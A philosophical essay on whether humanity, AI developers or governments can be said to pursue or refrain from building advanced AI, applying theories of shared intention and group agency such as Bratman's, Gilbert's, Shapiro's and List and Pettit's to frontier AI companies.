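# Can humanity as a whole be said to pursue or refrain from building advanced AI?

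## What it could mean to say that humanity is building AI

Whether humanity can do anything as a whole is a question in social ontology, the branch of philosophy that studies what groups are and how they act. The question comes up often in debates about advanced artificial intelligence (AI), because writers on every side make humanity, or an unspecified "we", the subject of their sentences. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, wrote in his essay *The Gentle Singularity* (June 2025) that "Humanity is close to building digital superintelligence", meaning AI well beyond human ability. The physicist Anthony Aguirre, who wants this work to stop, also writes about humanity in *Keep the Future Human* (2025), saying that "humanity can, very concretely, decide not to build our replacement". In the closing chapter, he calls the supposed inevitability of such systems "a choice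 masquerading as fate". Marshall (2026), in *The AI Debate About Human Sovereignty*, writes that "we are approaching a point" where machines could take over key decisions across global society.

Whether these writers' sentences are true depends on what they mean by saying that humanity is building AI. None of them means that every person on Earth is working on it, but what they do mean is harder to determine.

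### Who builds frontier AI

Frontier AI means the most capable general AI systems at a given time. A handful of companies and laboratories build them, according to *Leading AI companies*, an overview by the research institute Epoch AI. The big American developers are OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates the computing power each was using at the end of 2025. The estimates range from the equivalent of about 615,000 Nvidia H100s, a standard AI chip, at SpaceXAI to about 1.74 million at OpenAI.

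China comes second, some way behind the United States. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that since 2022 about 72% of the world's AI computing power has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic together earn from AI. The gap in the number of models is smaller. *Research and Development*, from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), counts 59 notable American models in 2025 and 35 Chinese ones. Companies, rather than universities or states, make more than nine in ten of the world's notable models, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*.

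A small group of people leads AI development in the United States. In September 2026 President Donald Trump signed a voluntary accord with industry leaders on internal controls and outside audits. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) names six of them: the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta and the chip designer Nvidia, the president of OpenAI, and Elon Musk, whose company xAI now belongs to SpaceX. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it is not law. The US government could, however, make laws that bind all of these companies, and the Chinese government has at least as much control over Chinese developers. Two governments could therefore control nearly all frontier development, though it affects far more people than the few who direct it, since OpenAI alone serves around one billion users.

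### Agents, groups and five readings

An agent is something that forms aims and beliefs and acts on them, as a person does. A group agent is a group whose organisation gives the group itself aims and judgements that it acts on. Companies and states are the usual examples. Shussett notes in the encyclopedia entry *Group Agency* that whether a group is an agent depends less on its size than on its structure and how its members interact.

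A non-agentive group consists of agents but is not an agent itself. Following the philosopher Carol Rovane, Collins in *Abilities and Obligations* counts a group as an agent if and only if there is a commitment to making its beliefs and preferences a single consistent set, even if they are still inconsistent. Carbon emitters are a non-agentive group on this test, and Collins holds that humanity is too.

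Something is common knowledge in a group when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. Two people who have agreed aloud to go for a walk have common knowledge of the plan, unlike two strangers who happen to take the same route.

With these terms in hand, "humanity is building AI" has at least five readings, each with its own truth condition:

- *Everyone does it.* True if each person, or at least most people, builds AI.
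- *It results from what people do.* True if AI comes about through the intentional behaviour of many people, whose doings depend on one another, whatever each of them is aiming at.
- *People share an intention to do it.* True if people intend to build AI together, in a way that links their plans, and this is common knowledge among them.
- *Humanity is a group agent that does it.* True if humanity has an organisation through which it forms aims and judgements of its own, and builds AI in acting on them.
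- *Someone does it in humanity's name.* True if those who build AI have humanity's authority to build it, so that their act counts as humanity's act.

The claim can also mean only that some humans are building AI, just as "humanity reached the Moon" may mean only that some humans got there. In this weaker sense humanity is certainly building AI, but the claim then implies nothing about what anyone outside the laboratories is doing or choosing.

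The meaning of "humanity" also varies. Ord (2020), in *Why it's time for a new ethical perspective on humanity*, includes the hundred billion people who came before us and the generations not yet born. *'Humanity'*, a philosophical paper on what the word refers to, cites a passage in Ord's book *The Precipice* where humanity seems to be something separate from the collection of humans, with their cooperation as a part of it. The question of who is building AI concerns only the living, since the dead and the unborn can't now build anything or stop building it.

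### A path through a forest

Collins has an example that separates the readings well. A passage through a forest might exist because the plants happened to grow that way, or because thousands of people, without any coordination, walked the same line over the years and gradually cleared it. Suppose the walkers made it, they all came from one village, and someone says, "The village made this path."

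The claim that the villagers made the path is true if it means that their combined walking produced it, even though none of them had a path in mind. It is false if it means that each villager made the path, even if every one of them walked there daily, because no single person's steps cleared it.

The villagers would have shared an intention if, for example, they had met one Sunday, agreed to tread down a path together, and set off, each counting on the others and aware that the others were doing the same. The village would have made the path as a group agent only if it had something like a council, with rules for deciding what the village wants and for assigning the work. Suppose the council votes for a path and sends three people with saws. The village has then made a path, even if the other villagers never go near the forest and some of them voted against it.

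In the last variant there is no council. Each villager signs a paper authorizing a forester to cut the path for them, and the forester cuts it in the village's name. A forester who cuts the path unasked and then announces that it is for the good of the village has not acted in the village's name, however much the villagers enjoy the path.

### The same readings for AI

If "humanity is building AI" means that everyone is building it, the claim is plainly false. Many people do contribute, since developers train their systems on text that millions of people wrote, and a billion users provide revenue and demand. But writing a forum post or asking a chatbot for a recipe is not building AI, just as walking through a forest once is not making a path.

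Those contributions make the sentence true on the reading that AI *results from what people do*. Investors, customers, chip makers and the people who wrote the training text all contribute, and they depend on each other. According to Stanford HAI, for example, one foundry in Taiwan makes the chips that supply almost all the computing power behind notable models. But the comparison with the walkers is limited, because the walkers contributed about equally and none of them was trying to make a path. In AI, a few companies do most of the work, and they do it on purpose. Altman describes OpenAI as "a superintelligence research company" before anything else. Similarly, "the village made it" would be a poor account of how the path got there if a bulldozer had cleared most of it and the walkers had only kept it open.

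Humanity as a whole has no *shared intention* to build AI. Aguirre reports that overwhelming majorities say they want slower and more careful development and do not want AI that would replace them. Even if he is wrong about the numbers, a shared intention requires people to intend something together, and most people have no plans about AI that could connect with anyone else's. The developers are a better candidate. Altman writes that "the whole industry, not just OpenAI" is building "a brain for the world", but rivals can each intend to build such a thing without intending to build it together.

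Whether *humanity is a group agent* is more contested than Collins allows when she lists it among the groups that all theorists agree are not agents. Ord grants that "humanity is not a coherent agent" but defends talking as though it were one, because every collective has disagreements and friction, and people still speak of a company's interests or a country's priorities. Sandberg (2025) goes further in *Civilizational Virtue, Civilizational Autonomy, and Existential Risks*, arguing that humanity shows collective agency through its institutions and treaties, such as the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which protects the ozone layer. He adds that humanity may now lack the coherent structure for full autonomy.

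Ord's comparison with companies is weaker than it looks. A company can be an agent despite its internal quarrels because it has a way to settle what it will do. Its board votes, and the losing side carries out the decision. Humanity has no such procedure for settling what it will do about AI. Ord may not need one, since his stated aim is to ask what people could accomplish if they acted together. That aim is a reason to think from humanity's point of view, but it does not show that humanity has made a decision.

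The remaining possibility is that AI is being built *in humanity's name*. A group can act through others, such as the "proxy agent" Shussett mentions, whom the group authorises to act on its behalf. OpenAI's charter, which Aguirre quotes, sets the goal of AI "that benefits all of humanity". But someone can benefit people without having their authority, as the example of the unasked forester shows. The central complaint of Truthdig's polemic *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence* is that the companies are going ahead without the people's consent. This is hard to dispute if "the people" means everyone whom AI affects. An elected government has a better claim than a company to act for others, but only for its own citizens.

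So "humanity is building AI" is true on one of the five readings. On that reading, it describes humanity only in the way a similar sentence would describe the village whose inhabitants happened to walk through the wood.

### Who "we" are in Aguirre's essay

Writers rarely keep to one reading. Aguirre, for example, writes with care but still moves between several. When he describes AI chips as the most complex technologies "we have ever crafted", he means the species, and his claim requires only that people's work led to the chips. When he calls an unchecked race "our current trajectory, and implicit choice", "our" includes billions of people who are not racing, although he writes that the economic incentives of a few huge companies drive the race. In "Via our governments, we can take control", "we" means citizens who act through states. And when he places the future "in the rest of our hands"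 rather than with a few chief executives, "our" excludes the people building AI.

The phrase about a choice masquerading as fate has the same problem. It conflates the claim that advanced AI is not inevitable with the claim that somebody is choosing it. The path in the forest was not inevitable, since it would not exist if the villagers had gone round by the road, but nobody chose it. Aguirre is right to deny that AI is fated, because it comes about only through what people do, but it doesn't follow that anyone is choosing it. He partly concedes this when he writes that such a momentous decision should be made "deliberately by humanity as a whole, not by default", which implies that humanity is not making it now. He could reply that those who are able to stop something and let it continue have also chosen it. That is often right, but then the choice belongs to the governments and companies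 that could stop AI, not to humanity.

In *Handing over humanity*, Teslo (2026) records the opposite slip. Someone who builds AI at one of the big laboratories told her what he expected "once we achieve superintelligence, which we cannot stop at this point". The first "we" most naturally refers to the people doing the work, each of whom can at least stop doing his own part, but the second must refer to some larger body, the industry or the world. By using one word for both, he made his own job sound as unstoppable as the tides, to use Teslo's comparison.

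### Explanation, advice and blame

The reading a speaker needs depends on the sentence's purpose. If the purpose is to explain how AI came about, it can be enough that AI resulted from what many people did. Collins argues that people care whether feet or plants made the passage because they want to know whether there was agency behind it, and that this is a reason to credit even an unorganised group with abilities. But if the sentence is meant to guide action, there must be someone who can follow the guidance.

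Lawford-Smith (2015), in *What 'We'?*, makes this complaint about appeals on climate change and poverty. She argues that "we must act" can be short for "each of us must act" in two kinds of case. In one, success takes a contribution from everybody, as when a supermarket will drop plastic bags only if no customer complains. In the other, every extra contribution does some good, as with donations for mosquito nets. In other cases, "each of us must act" is bad advice. Suppose three friends come across a car that will start only if all three push, but two of them dislike the driver and sit down by the road. It would be good if all three pushed, but it does not follow that the third should push alone.

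Aguirre's sentence "Humanity must choose to close the Gates" (to stop short of smarter-than-human AI) is hard to read as advice to each person, because most people have no AI project to give up. For the few developers, the situation looks closer to the supermarket case, since one company that carries on can spoil the result. But a developer whose rivals have already refused to stop is also in the position of the third friend, and in Lawford-Smith's treatment, what the third friend ought to do depends on the other two. A government can decide to follow the advice and act on it, but only within its own reach.

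Blame requires still more. Lawford-Smith points out that even for a single person, causing a harm is usually not enough. People also want to know whether she intended it, could reasonably have foreseen it, or was negligent or reckless. By that test, the walkers who trampled a rare orchid on their way through the forest may not be to blame. But a company that has set out to build superintelligence, and whose own chief executive writes of "serious challenges to confront", cannot claim that any resulting harm was an unforeseeable side effect of doing something else.

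## Shared intention: do the developers of AI act together?

Developers are the most likely group to be building AI together, because there are only a few of them, they watch each other closely, and each is trying to build much the same thing. But people can do the same thing at the same time without doing it together, and since the 1980s philosophers have developed several theories of the difference. Most of their examples are about individual people. The theories also apply to companies if companies are group agents with intentions of their own.

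### Marta, José and the stranger

Gilbert (2022), in *A Simple Theory of Acting Together*, describes two people, Marta and José, walking to the bank together. Suppose a stranger is going the same way at the same speed. All three keep out of each other's way, each does what suits them best given what the others do, and all of them know this, but only Marta and José are walking together. Bratman (2008), in *Modest Sociality and the Distinctiveness of Intention*, uses a similar stranger to show what a theory of acting together has to explain.

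For Michael Bratman, the difference is that Marta and José have plans that refer to each other. Bratman, in *A Planning Theory of Acting Together*, builds a shared intention out of five parts, which for this walk are:

1. Marta and José each intend that the two of them walk to the bank.
2. Each intends that this come about partly through the other's intention. Marta can't satisfy this condition by putting José in the boot of a car.
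3. Each intends that their detailed plans fit together, or "mesh", and that they respond to each other in ways that keep the walk going.
4. Each will keep the intention if the other does, and drop it if the other does, other things being equal.
5. All of this is more or less out in the open between them.

The stranger expects Marta and José to keep walking, and he may plan around it, but he doesn't intend it. If José twists his ankle, Marta has a reason to help him that the stranger lacks, because José's getting to the bank is part of what she intends. The stranger may even be hoping to slow them both down.

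Margaret Gilbert thinks that this leaves out what the walkers owe each other. If José suddenly stops, Marta can demand that he go on, which the stranger cannot. Gilbert explains this by a joint commitment, a commitment that the parties make together and that none can cancel alone. Her conditions are:

- The parties openly express their readiness to be committed together to a goal, and this is common knowledge among them. They can also agree to let one person or a procedure set the goal for them.
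- They are then committed to pursue the goal "as a body", which means acting as much as they can like a single agent who has that goal.
- Each acts in the light of this commitment in order to promote the goal.

On Gilbert's account, neither walker needs to want to reach the bank. Marta and José may each privately plan to stop on the way, but reaching the bank remains their shared goal until they give it up together. Bratman replies that people who share an intention often have obligations to each other, but don't need to. For example, two admirers of Ayn Rand could sing a duet after each has said that neither owes the other anything. Gilbert can accept some cases of this kind, since she allows that people can walk together on the understanding that either may stop at any time.

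John Searle thinks the difference lies in each participant's mind. Ludwig (2007), in *Foundations of Social Reality in Collective Intentional Behavior*, quotes Searle's example of people in a park who run to a shelter when it starts to rain, and of dancers who make exactly the same movements as part of an outdoor ballet. Searle requires each dancer to have a "we-intention", of the form "we intend to do this", and to intend her own movements as part of what "we" are doing. He denies that we-intentions reduce to ordinary individual intentions plus beliefs about other people. He also denies that there are group minds, so a person can have a we-intention and be mistaken about everyone else. José could stroll beside the stranger thinking "we are walking to the bank" and have a we-intention that the stranger doesn't share.

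The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Shared Agency* describes two accounts by Raimo Tuomela. In the earlier one, written with Kaarlo Miller, a member of a group intends to do her part, believes that the conditions for success hold, and believes that the members mutually believe this. Tuomela later required people to act in the "we-mode", for group reasons that all the participants share. Shussett explains that people in the we-mode start from what "we" intend and work out their own intentions from there. Marta's reason for going on is that she and José are going to the bank together, not that she needs cash, as the stranger does.

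### The tests applied to rivals

OpenAI and Anthropic each intend to build advanced AI. On Bratman's account, the question is whether either intends that the two of them build it together. If OpenAI did, it would have reason to help Anthropic when Anthropic fell behind, and to avoid plans that got in Anthropic's way. But OpenAI competes with Anthropic for customers and researchers, which does get in Anthropic's way. OpenAI expects Anthropic to carry on and takes this into account, as the stranger does with Marta and José.

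For Bratman's fourth condition to hold, each developer must be able to regard the outcome as depending on its own intention. It is not enough that, as many people in the industry say, they keep going only because their competitors do. *Massively Shared Agency* (Shapiro 2011) describes three friends planning a party, each happy to go ahead as long as at least one of the others helps. None of them is indispensable, so none can regard the party as depending on his own intention. Bratman could answer that without one of them it would be a different party, given by different people. This may work for three friends, but no developer's plans depend on exactly which companies are in the industry. People who say that AI would arrive even if their own company stopped are saying that their company does not settle whether the industry builds it, so on Bratman's theory it is hard to see how the company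 could intend that the industry build it.

Gilbert's test is simpler to apply. If one developer gave up frontier work, the others could not complain that it had let them down. They never told each other that they were ready to be committed to building AI together, and any of them can leave without asking the rest. On Gilbert's theory, however, developers who say they do not want the race could still be jointly committed to it, just as Marta and José can be jointly committed to a walk that both secretly hope to cut short.

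The developers come closest to meeting Tuomela and Miller's early conditions, and Searle's objection to those conditions fits the developers well. He imagines business-school graduates who have all read Adam Smith. Each sets out to get rich, believing that this is how he will do his part in helping humanity, and each knows that the others believe the same. Searle holds that they meet the conditions but are not cooperating. AI companies whose charters mention benefiting humanity are in much the same position when they compete. Searle would count the graduates as cooperating if they had made a pact to help humanity in this way, but the AI companies have made no such pact.

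Altman's remark about "a brain for the world" could express a we-intention in Searle's sense, since one person can have such an intention alone, but he would have to see OpenAI's work as one part of a larger job. The companies haven't divided up that job, however, and each trains its own complete systems. Tuomela's later account fits them even less well, because it requires a reason that the whole group shares. A company can build AI in order to get there first, but a group of rivals can't share that reason, because they have no common competitor.

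### Chess players and shoppers

Rivals can act together. Two chess players each want to win, yet they are playing a game together. Bratman sets competitive activities aside when he explains meshing plans, but his theory can include them if the plans need to mesh only up to a point. Both players intend that they play, by the same rules and in turn, and their plans conflict only over who wins. If one drops her glasses, the other will wait while she looks for them, because he wants to play against someone who can see the board.

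Two shoppers who reach for the last jar of honey also respond to each other. One speeds up because the other does, and both know this. But neither intends that they reach for it together, and each would prefer that the other weren't there. Bratman gives the example of two soldiers fighting to the death, who constantly respond to each other without pursuing any joint activity.

One difference between the two kinds of case is what happens when the opponent goes away. The chess player no longer has a game, even if the tournament awards him the point, whereas the shopper gets the honey. A developer whose rivals all closed down would still have its models, and probably more customers, so in this respect the developers are like the shoppers.

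The word "race" makes this harder to see, because a real race, like a game of chess, is something people do together. Runners agree on a starting time and a finishing line, but AI developers have agreed on neither. Developers do follow rules, such as contract law, but so do shoppers when they don't shove each other. Such rules limit how people may compete without giving them anything to do together. And developers who say they would slow down if the others did are wishing there were no race, while runners who enter a race normally want it to take place.

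*On Collective Action* (Kisolo-Ssonko, 2014) quotes Tenzing Norgay's account of climbing Everest, in which he complains about the "foolish talk about who got there first" after he and Edmund Hillary came down. The two men signed a statement that they had reached the summit together. By contrast, rival AI companies seem unlikely to sign such a statement, since they are competing to get there first.

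Perhaps pressure could replace goodwill. The lecture notes *Joint Action Lecture 08* describe a walk "in the Tarantino sense", where guns keep two people walking together. On Bratman's conditions, they can still share an intention despite the coercion. The threats support the joint walk because each walker wants the other to keep up. AI companies also put pressure on each other, and one company's progress may well make the others hurry, but that company would rather they fell behind.

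### What the companies do share

The developers depend on each other and on many of the same suppliers. But Kisolo-Ssonko points out that even a person typing alone depends on the people who made the computer. He adds that when a driver stops for pedestrians, the driver and the pedestrians respond to each other without acting together in the relevant sense. So relying on the same chip foundry doesn't mean that the developers act together.

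A developer and its chip supplier may well share an intention about their contract, such as that the supplier will deliver a certain number of chips by June. The supplier can have the same arrangement with the developer's rivals. But it doesn't follow that the developer and its rivals share an intention, because shared intentions don't pass along a chain of contracts. Similarly, if Marta is walking to the bank with José, and José has arranged to have lunch with Ana, it doesn't follow that Marta is having lunch with Ana.

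AI developers also build on each other's published research. In 2017 researchers at Google published the transformer, the design behind most of today's large language models, and other companies built on it. This resembles a case of Searle's that Ludwig discusses. Smith is pouring the ingredients for a hollandaise sauce, and Jones notices and takes the opportunity to stir. Their actions produce the sauce, but they haven't intentionally made it together, even if each thinks he is taking advantage of the other. Two laboratories that wrote a paper together, by contrast, would share an intention, but it would be an intention to write that paper.

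Common standards are the best candidate for a shared intention among AI developers. Companies that negotiate a technical standard, or sign an accord like that of September 2026, can share an intention to keep to the agreement. Depending on its terms, they may also be jointly committed to it. But the agreement is about how each company will build AI, so it doesn't mean they are building AI together.

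The lecture notes also define a weaker notion, a collective goal, which the developers might have. An outcome is a collective goal of several agents' actions if the actions are coordinated and this kind of coordination would normally make the outcome more likely. The coordination need not come from the agents' minds. When two people lift a block by pulling on opposite ends of a rope, the rope can coordinate their actions, and scent trails may do the same for ants. The market and the flow of published results could similarly be said to coordinate the developers and make advanced AI more likely, in which case advanced AI would be their collective goal. But the notes treat the definition as too broad for joint action, and a collective goal of this kind does not imply cooperation.

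### Working for a plan one does not care about

People inside a single company do act together, though many of them may not care what the company is trying to achieve. Scott Shapiro argues that Bratman and Gilbert both require too much commitment from such people. In his example, Abel offers Baker and Charlie $1,000 each to do as he tells them, then has Baker scrape the old paint off his house and Charlie put on the new. Halfway through, Charlie says he is quitting, and Baker replies that it doesn't matter, since he will be paid anyway. Baker evidently never intended that the two of them paint the house. But Shapiro says that if Charlie changes his mind and finishes the job, they will have intentionally painted it together.

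What connects Baker and Charlie is Abel's plan. Shapiro holds that a group acts together when:

1. There is a shared plan for the group to do something.
2. Each member intentionally follows his or her part of it.
3. The members settle their conflicts about it peacefully and openly.
4. All of this is common knowledge.
5. The thing gets done because there is such a plan and the members follow it.

A large group shares a plan if someone designed it so that the members could carry out a joint activity by following it, and most of them accept it. Accepting a plan means doing one's own part and letting the others do theirs. The members don't have to know the whole plan, but they must be able to find out what it requires of them and of the people they deal with.

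Shapiro calls action on this scale "massively shared agency" and thinks that it usually needs authority. He describes some friends who could neither coordinate in storms nor decide where to stop on one sailing trip, so they appoint a captain for the next. When their plans conflict, she can give an order, so they don't have to bargain. In a large organisation this authority belongs to an office, such as that of chief executive, so it survives when one person replaces another.

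All this describes an AI company well. An engineer whose job is to make training runs faster may not care whether her employer ever builds superintelligence, and may even hope that it fails. If she does her work and lets her colleagues do theirs, she is still taking part in the company's project. Shapiro prefers to say that such people "participate", because employees of a big company who have never heard of each other can hardly be said to work together. The same is true of a state programme run by a ministry, though a very secret programme might not qualify if its workers could not find out what the people around them were doing.

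People further from the centre are less clearly taking part. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a graduate student whose research is funded because the United States wants to win the space race. He cares about his career and mortgage, not about beating the Soviet Union. Whether he counts as a participant on Shapiro's account depends on whether the government planned a role for him or merely funded more physicists in the hope that some would be useful. Someone who pays for a chatbot is even further from the centre, since the company has given her no role in building anything.

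### From a company to the species

Shapiro's theory sets no upper limit on the size of a group, but humanity lacks a plan. Each developer has a plan for its own staff, and these plans compete. If some institution drew up a plan for humanity to build AI, with parts for people to play, and most people knowingly accepted it and carried it out, then humanity could be said to be building AI. Even then, Shapiro would not count anyone who rejected the plan as acting with those who accepted it.

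A defender of the larger claim could point out that Shapiro allows people to divide up a job as they go, without anyone designing the whole plan in advance. If Abel had given no instructions, Baker might have picked up the scraper and Charlie might have said that in that case he would paint. But Baker and Charlie already knew that the job was to paint the house, and each accepted what the other had chosen to do. Most people have never taken on the job of building AI in this way, even if the world has divided up the work, with some people making chips, others training models and the rest using them.

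Going along with AI is not enough to share an intention either. Shapiro observes that men who take off their hats in church normally follow the same rule without sharing a plan, unlike dancers in a chorus line who take off their hats together. People who use AI or put up with it have even less in common than the men in church, because they are not all following one rule.

### Theories made for small groups

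Theories about people going for a walk may not be a fair way to judge an industry, let alone humanity. Bratman limits his theory to small groups in which nobody has authority over anyone else, which excludes even an orchestra with a conductor. He also claims only that his conditions are sufficient for sharing an intention, not that they are necessary, so the developers' failure to meet them doesn't prove that they share no intention.

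But this objection has limited force here. There are only about as many leading companies as members of a small committee, and their heads can talk to each other directly, so size does not explain why they fail the test. Bratman also says that the function of a shared intention is to coordinate what people do and plan in pursuit of a joint aim, and to give them a framework for bargaining over how to achieve it. Any other kind of shared intention would presumably have to serve similar functions, and nothing seems to serve them for the developers when it comes to building AI.

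Some of these theories are meant to cover large groups too. Gilbert says her account can cover people who do not know of each other as individuals, and Shapiro developed his specifically for large organisations. But the developers of AI, as a group, have neither committed themselves together, as Gilbert's account requires, nor accepted a common plan, as Shapiro's requires.

The objection is right that one theory may not fit every kind of group. Butterfill (2025) argues that some phenomena can be correctly explained only in terms of individuals, while others require treating the group itself as a subject. Shussett reports Christian List and Philip Pettit's view that a group can, at least in certain circumstances, be an agent without its members having a joint intention. So humanity could be building AI as a group agent even though neither the developers nor people in general share an intention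 to build it.

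## Group agency: does humanity meet the conditions?

People can act together without forming a group agent. In *Five elements of group agency*, Pettit (2023) imagines people on a beach who see a child in danger in the water. Nobody is able or willing to go in alone, but everyone can see that they could form a chain, so they form one and save the child. They have acted together by Bratman's standards, but Pettit denies that they are a group agent, because nothing about the group settles what it would have done if there had been a life raft, or if they had been hiking and the child had been on a crumbling cliff edge. One could only guess what plan such helpful people would have come up with.

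A company, unlike the people on the beach, has a standing way of making plans. If its chip supplier goes bankrupt, certain people have the job of finding another, even after some of the staff leave. If humanity is a group agent that is building AI, it should have something similar. But if a laboratory announced that it could no longer control its newest system, we could say who in the company would have to decide what to do and which officials could overrule them, but not who would decide for humanity, or how.

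### Four accounts of a group agent

Philip Pettit and Christian List begin their account with agents of any kind. As *A Constitutive Account Of Group Agency* (2016) summarises it, an agent needs beliefs, desires or preferences, and a capacity to process these and act on them. Even a robot that stands fallen bottles upright can qualify. It registers which bottles are lying down, has the goal of getting them upright, and adjusts its movements to each bottle's size and position. A sunflower that turns towards the sun doesn't qualify, because it copes with too little variation. As Shussett notes, List and Pettit look at how a system behaves, not at what it is made of. Lacking a brain therefore doesn't disqualify a company, or humanity, from being an agent.

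Pettit adds that the members of a human group must knowingly go along with what the group requires of them and let the others play their parts. They don't have to like it, so someone who takes a job to avoid starvation is still a member of the company. The members go along with a "voice", either a person's or a procedure's, that settles what the group wants and believes. Having a voice also lets the group make commitments. If a board announces that the company intends to stop training a model, and the company carries on, the board can't excuse itself by saying it misread the company's intentions, because its announcement gave the company that intention.

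In his 1979 account of companies, Peter French looks for a "corporate internal decision structure", which is a chart of positions and levels within the company together with rules, including company policy, for recognising which decisions are the company's own. If an engineer decides over lunch that a new model is ready and puts it online, the company has not decided to release it. It would have done so if the committee in charge of releases had approved the model in line with company policy, even if some members had voted against it.

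Carol Rovane's test for agency, which Collins borrows, is a commitment to overall rational unity. An agent has to aim to make its beliefs consistent, accept what they imply, rank its options without circularity, and work out what would be best all things considered. It also has to treat any failure to do these things as a mistake. If one ministry subsidises AI laboratories to speed them up while another taxes them to slow them down, their government has a problem it ought to fix. But neither Japan nor Brazil has made a mistake if Japan subsidises laboratories and Brazil taxes them.

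Rovane holds that an agent, whether a single human being or a group, exists only through "effort and will" (quoted in Shussett). Members of a group agent suffer what she calls rational fragmentation, because some of their thinking belongs to the group. For example, an engineer who believes that a launch is reckless may spend her working day reasoning as though the launch date were settled.

Holly Lawford-Smith's conditions are the easiest to meet. She starts from a proposal by Pettit and David Schweikard, who want the members to act jointly in setting up common goals, in setting up a body of judgements to guide the pursuit of those goals, and in choosing who will act. They also want procedures for developing the goals and judgements later. Lawford-Smith thinks that this asks too much, since one person can do a good deal of it on everyone else's behalf. She requires only that:

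1. Somebody, alone or with others, sets up compatible goals for the group and a procedure for giving people roles in pursuing them.
2. At least two people intend to take the goals, the procedure and its results into account in their own decisions.
3. At least one of the people involved assigns the roles.

A gardening club could meet these conditions in an afternoon. One villager decides that the club will plant bulbs along the road and proposes drawing lots to assign the digging, and her neighbours agree to take part. Members must take the results into account but don't always have to obey them, so a neighbour who is assigned the churchyard but goes to her sister's wedding instead is still a member.

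### Three blocs vote on a pause

A group whose members disagree needs some way to form a single view. In the seventeenth century, Thomas Hobbes thought that majority voting could do this. Pettit argues that it can't do so reliably, because a group's majority votes can contradict each other even when each member's views are consistent.

Suppose that three equally powerful blocs of countries agree that AI development should pause if, and only if, AI is dangerous and a pause is verifiable. They then vote on each point:

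| | AI is dangerous | A pause is verifiable | AI development should pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bloc A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Bloc B | Yes | No | No |
| Bloc C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each bloc has followed the agreed rule, but the majority views taken together break it. Most accept that AI is dangerous and most accept that a pause is verifiable, but most refuse to pause. Pettit calls this the discursive dilemma. A group can't count on both following its members' views on every question and keeping its own views consistent.

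Requiring a larger majority wouldn't help. List and Pettit proved that no procedure for combining judgements on connected questions like these can meet four conditions at once:

- *Universal domain:* it works for any consistent views that the members might hold.
- *Collective rationality:* it always gives the group a complete and consistent set of views.
- *Anonymity:* it makes no difference which member holds which view.
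- *Systematicity:* it settles every question in the same way, using only the members' views on that question.

The three blocs show why. "AI is dangerous", "a pause is verifiable", and "AI development should not pause" each have the support of two blocs. A procedure that treats all blocs alike and all questions alike must therefore accept all three statements or reject all three. If it accepts them, the group contradicts itself as the majority did. If it rejects them, the group holds that AI isn't dangerous, that a pause isn't verifiable, and that AI development should pause, which also breaks the agreed rule.

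So the blocs have to give something up. They could drop anonymity and let Bloc A decide, which leads to a pause in AI development. They could drop systematicity by voting only on danger and verification and applying the rule to the results, which also leads to a pause. Or they could vote only on the pause itself, which leads to no pause. The last two methods both look fair but lead to opposite results, so the blocs' opinions alone don't settle what the group thinks.

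Pettit's own remedy is a straw vote. The members vote on one question at a time and check each result against the earlier ones. When results conflict, the members discuss which vote to give up. In this case they might decide that inspections are less reliable than they had thought, and reject the pause for that reason. The group would then hold a view about inspections that two of its three members had voted against, which is why Pettit says such a group has to make up a mind of its own. If the members refuse to give up any of the votes, the group fails as an agent and may have to dissolve.

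Which vote they give up matters because a group agent has to respond when circumstances change. Suppose someone invents a much better way to find hidden data centres. A group that refused to pause because it doubted verification should now reconsider, but a group that refused because it thought AI was harmless should not. The bare majority has no such reason for its refusal. To predict what it will do next, we have to look at the separate blocs and notice that Bloc B is likely to change its vote, just as we would have to look at the individuals on the beach to predict what they would have done with a life raft.

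Humanity doesn't even vote on these questions. Governments, companies and members of the public answer them separately, and nobody has to resolve conflicts between their answers. One summit could declare AI dangerous and a later one could declare a pause verifiable, without either deciding whether to pause. A cabinet split like the three blocs, by contrast, would have to instruct the laboratories or knowingly let them carry on.

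### From a company to humanity

The four accounts give much the same results when one applies them to the groups that might control AI:

| | French: a structure that makes decisions the group's own | List and Pettit: beliefs and aims that the group acts on | Rovane: a commitment to rational unity | Lawford-Smith: common goals and roles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An AI company | Yes | Yes | Yes, at least about its business | Yes |
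| A state | Yes | Yes | Mostly, though ministries may conflict | Yes |
| The United Nations | Yes | Yes, within narrow limits | Doubtful, since its members mostly argue from their own interests | Yes, with states as its members |
| Humanity | No | No, only its members and their organisations have them | No | No |

The United Nations is the hardest case. It has offices, rules and a budget, and it can send peacekeepers to a border without every person's approval. It can do much less about AI, because its General Assembly can only recommend that countries stop building a certain kind of system, and the United States and China can each veto a binding Security Council resolution.

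Even a stronger UN would not obviously be humanity. In *Two theories of group agency*, Strohmaier (2019) discusses distinct groups that always have exactly the same members. Suppose everyone alive joined both a world chess federation and a world church, and the federation scheduled its finals for Sundays while the church forbade games on Sundays. Both would be group agents made up of all human beings, but they couldn't both be humanity, because humanity would then have both scheduled the finals and forbidden them. An organisation that included everyone would still need some further authority over what its members do in order to speak for humanity.

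Lawford-Smith's conditions have a similar gap, since two people are enough to meet them. Two neighbours could form a group called the Committee of Humanity, adopt the goal of building safe AI, and assign each other tasks. They would be a group agent with two members. Most of the other eight billion people would not know the group existed, so they could not take its goals and decisions into account in their own, which membership requires.

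Many people don't want advanced AI, but this is a weaker objection to saying that humanity is pursuing it than it seems, because members of a group agent may go along unwillingly. A world government could build AI in humanity's name even if most of its citizens objected but still paid the taxes that funded it. Those citizens would be going along with the government's decisions about who should do what, however, while people who merely put up with AI have no such decisions to go along with.

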